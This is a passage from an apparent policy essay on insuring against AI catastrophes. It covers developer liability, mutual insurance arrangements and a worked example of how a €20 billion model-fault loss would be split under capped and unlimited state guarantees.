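Trout sets out one version of such a law in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. The developer alone would be liable for certain AI catastrophes, even if it had done nothing wrong, up to a limit well above what it could pay from its own funds. It would have to carry insurance for this liability. Trout argues that a limit much above $200 billion would reduce how much developers built without making them more careful.

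Trout also gives a good reason for making developers pay in advance. The companies that get furthest ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger, and the distant possibility of a lawsuit won't worry them much. They would have to pay a premium every year, whether or not they believed in the risk. However, making the developer alone liable would give businesses that use its models less reason to be careful. A hospital that ignored repeated warnings about a model should probably bear some of the cost.

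Members of a mutual can monitor one another closely, as American nuclear operators do. Their mutual requires them to belong to an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout describes how the institute once got a utility's two most senior executives dismissed by taking warnings they had ignored to the board and the regulator. GAREAT seems unlikely to do that to an AI company, since its members are insurers and it has no relationship with the developer.

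National schemes would have limited power over foreign developers. Spain could require a fee from any company selling AI models there, but a developer that gave its model away would have no Spanish sales to charge. If that developer had few assets in Europe, a lawsuit might also recover little. Policyholders or taxpayers would therefore bear some of the cost under any of the four designs.

### A €20 billion loss

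Suppose the model fault lasts five weeks instead of one, so that each of the 20,000 firms loses €1 million. The losses total €20 billion, all insured and all in one country, and the scheme covers the event. Insurers and reinsurers pay the first €2.5 billion. The state guarantee then pays up to €10 billion in one case and without limit in the other. If the scheme runs out of money, it cuts all claims by the same percentage. The last two columns assume that the law makes the developer pay €3 billion before anyone else does. Amounts are in billions of euros, except in the bottom row.

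| Who bears the loss | €10bn cap | No limit | €10bn cap, developer pays | No limit, developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Insurers and reinsurers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| State | 10.0 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 14.5 |
| Firms, unpaid | 7.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Payment to each firm | €625,000 | €1m | €775,000 | €1m |

If the developer pays nothing, the cap saves taxpayers €7.5 billion and costs each firm €375,000. If the developer pays its €3 billion, the money goes to the victims under the cap and to taxpayers under the unlimited guarantee. If the developer paid nothing and the fault also bankrupted the reinsurers, wiping out the €2.5 billion of private money, each firm would get only €500,000 under the cap. Under the unlimited guarantee, the state would presumably pay the full €20 billion.

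The cap would also be difficult to apply while the losses were still growing. The Valencia floods cost the Consorcio about 42 percent more than its first estimate. With an error of that size, the first estimate for the model fault would be about €14.1 billion, and a minister following the Australian rules would cut claims by about 11 percent. The right cut would be 37.5 percent, but the minister can't increase the cut later. The scheme would owe about €17.7 billion but have only €12.5 billion. A much larger cut at the start would avoid the shortfall, but some firms might go bankrupt while they waited for the rest of their money.

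Trout and colleagues argue that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers withdrew their cover. Those figures are speculative, but they suggest that leaving €7.5 billion unpaid could cost a country more than paying it would. But an unlimited guarantee would commit taxpayers to rescuing firms that had relied on a single AI model and never prepared for its failure.

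One way to reduce that cost is to make each firm bear its first week of losses, or €200,000. Under the unlimited guarantee, the state would then pay €13.5 billion instead of €17.5 billion if the developer contributed nothing. Each firm would also have a reason to keep a second system ready, because it could save the whole €200,000 by switching immediately. Under the cap, this waiting period wouldn't change the payments in this example, because the remaining €16 billion of claims would still exceed the €12.5 billion available.
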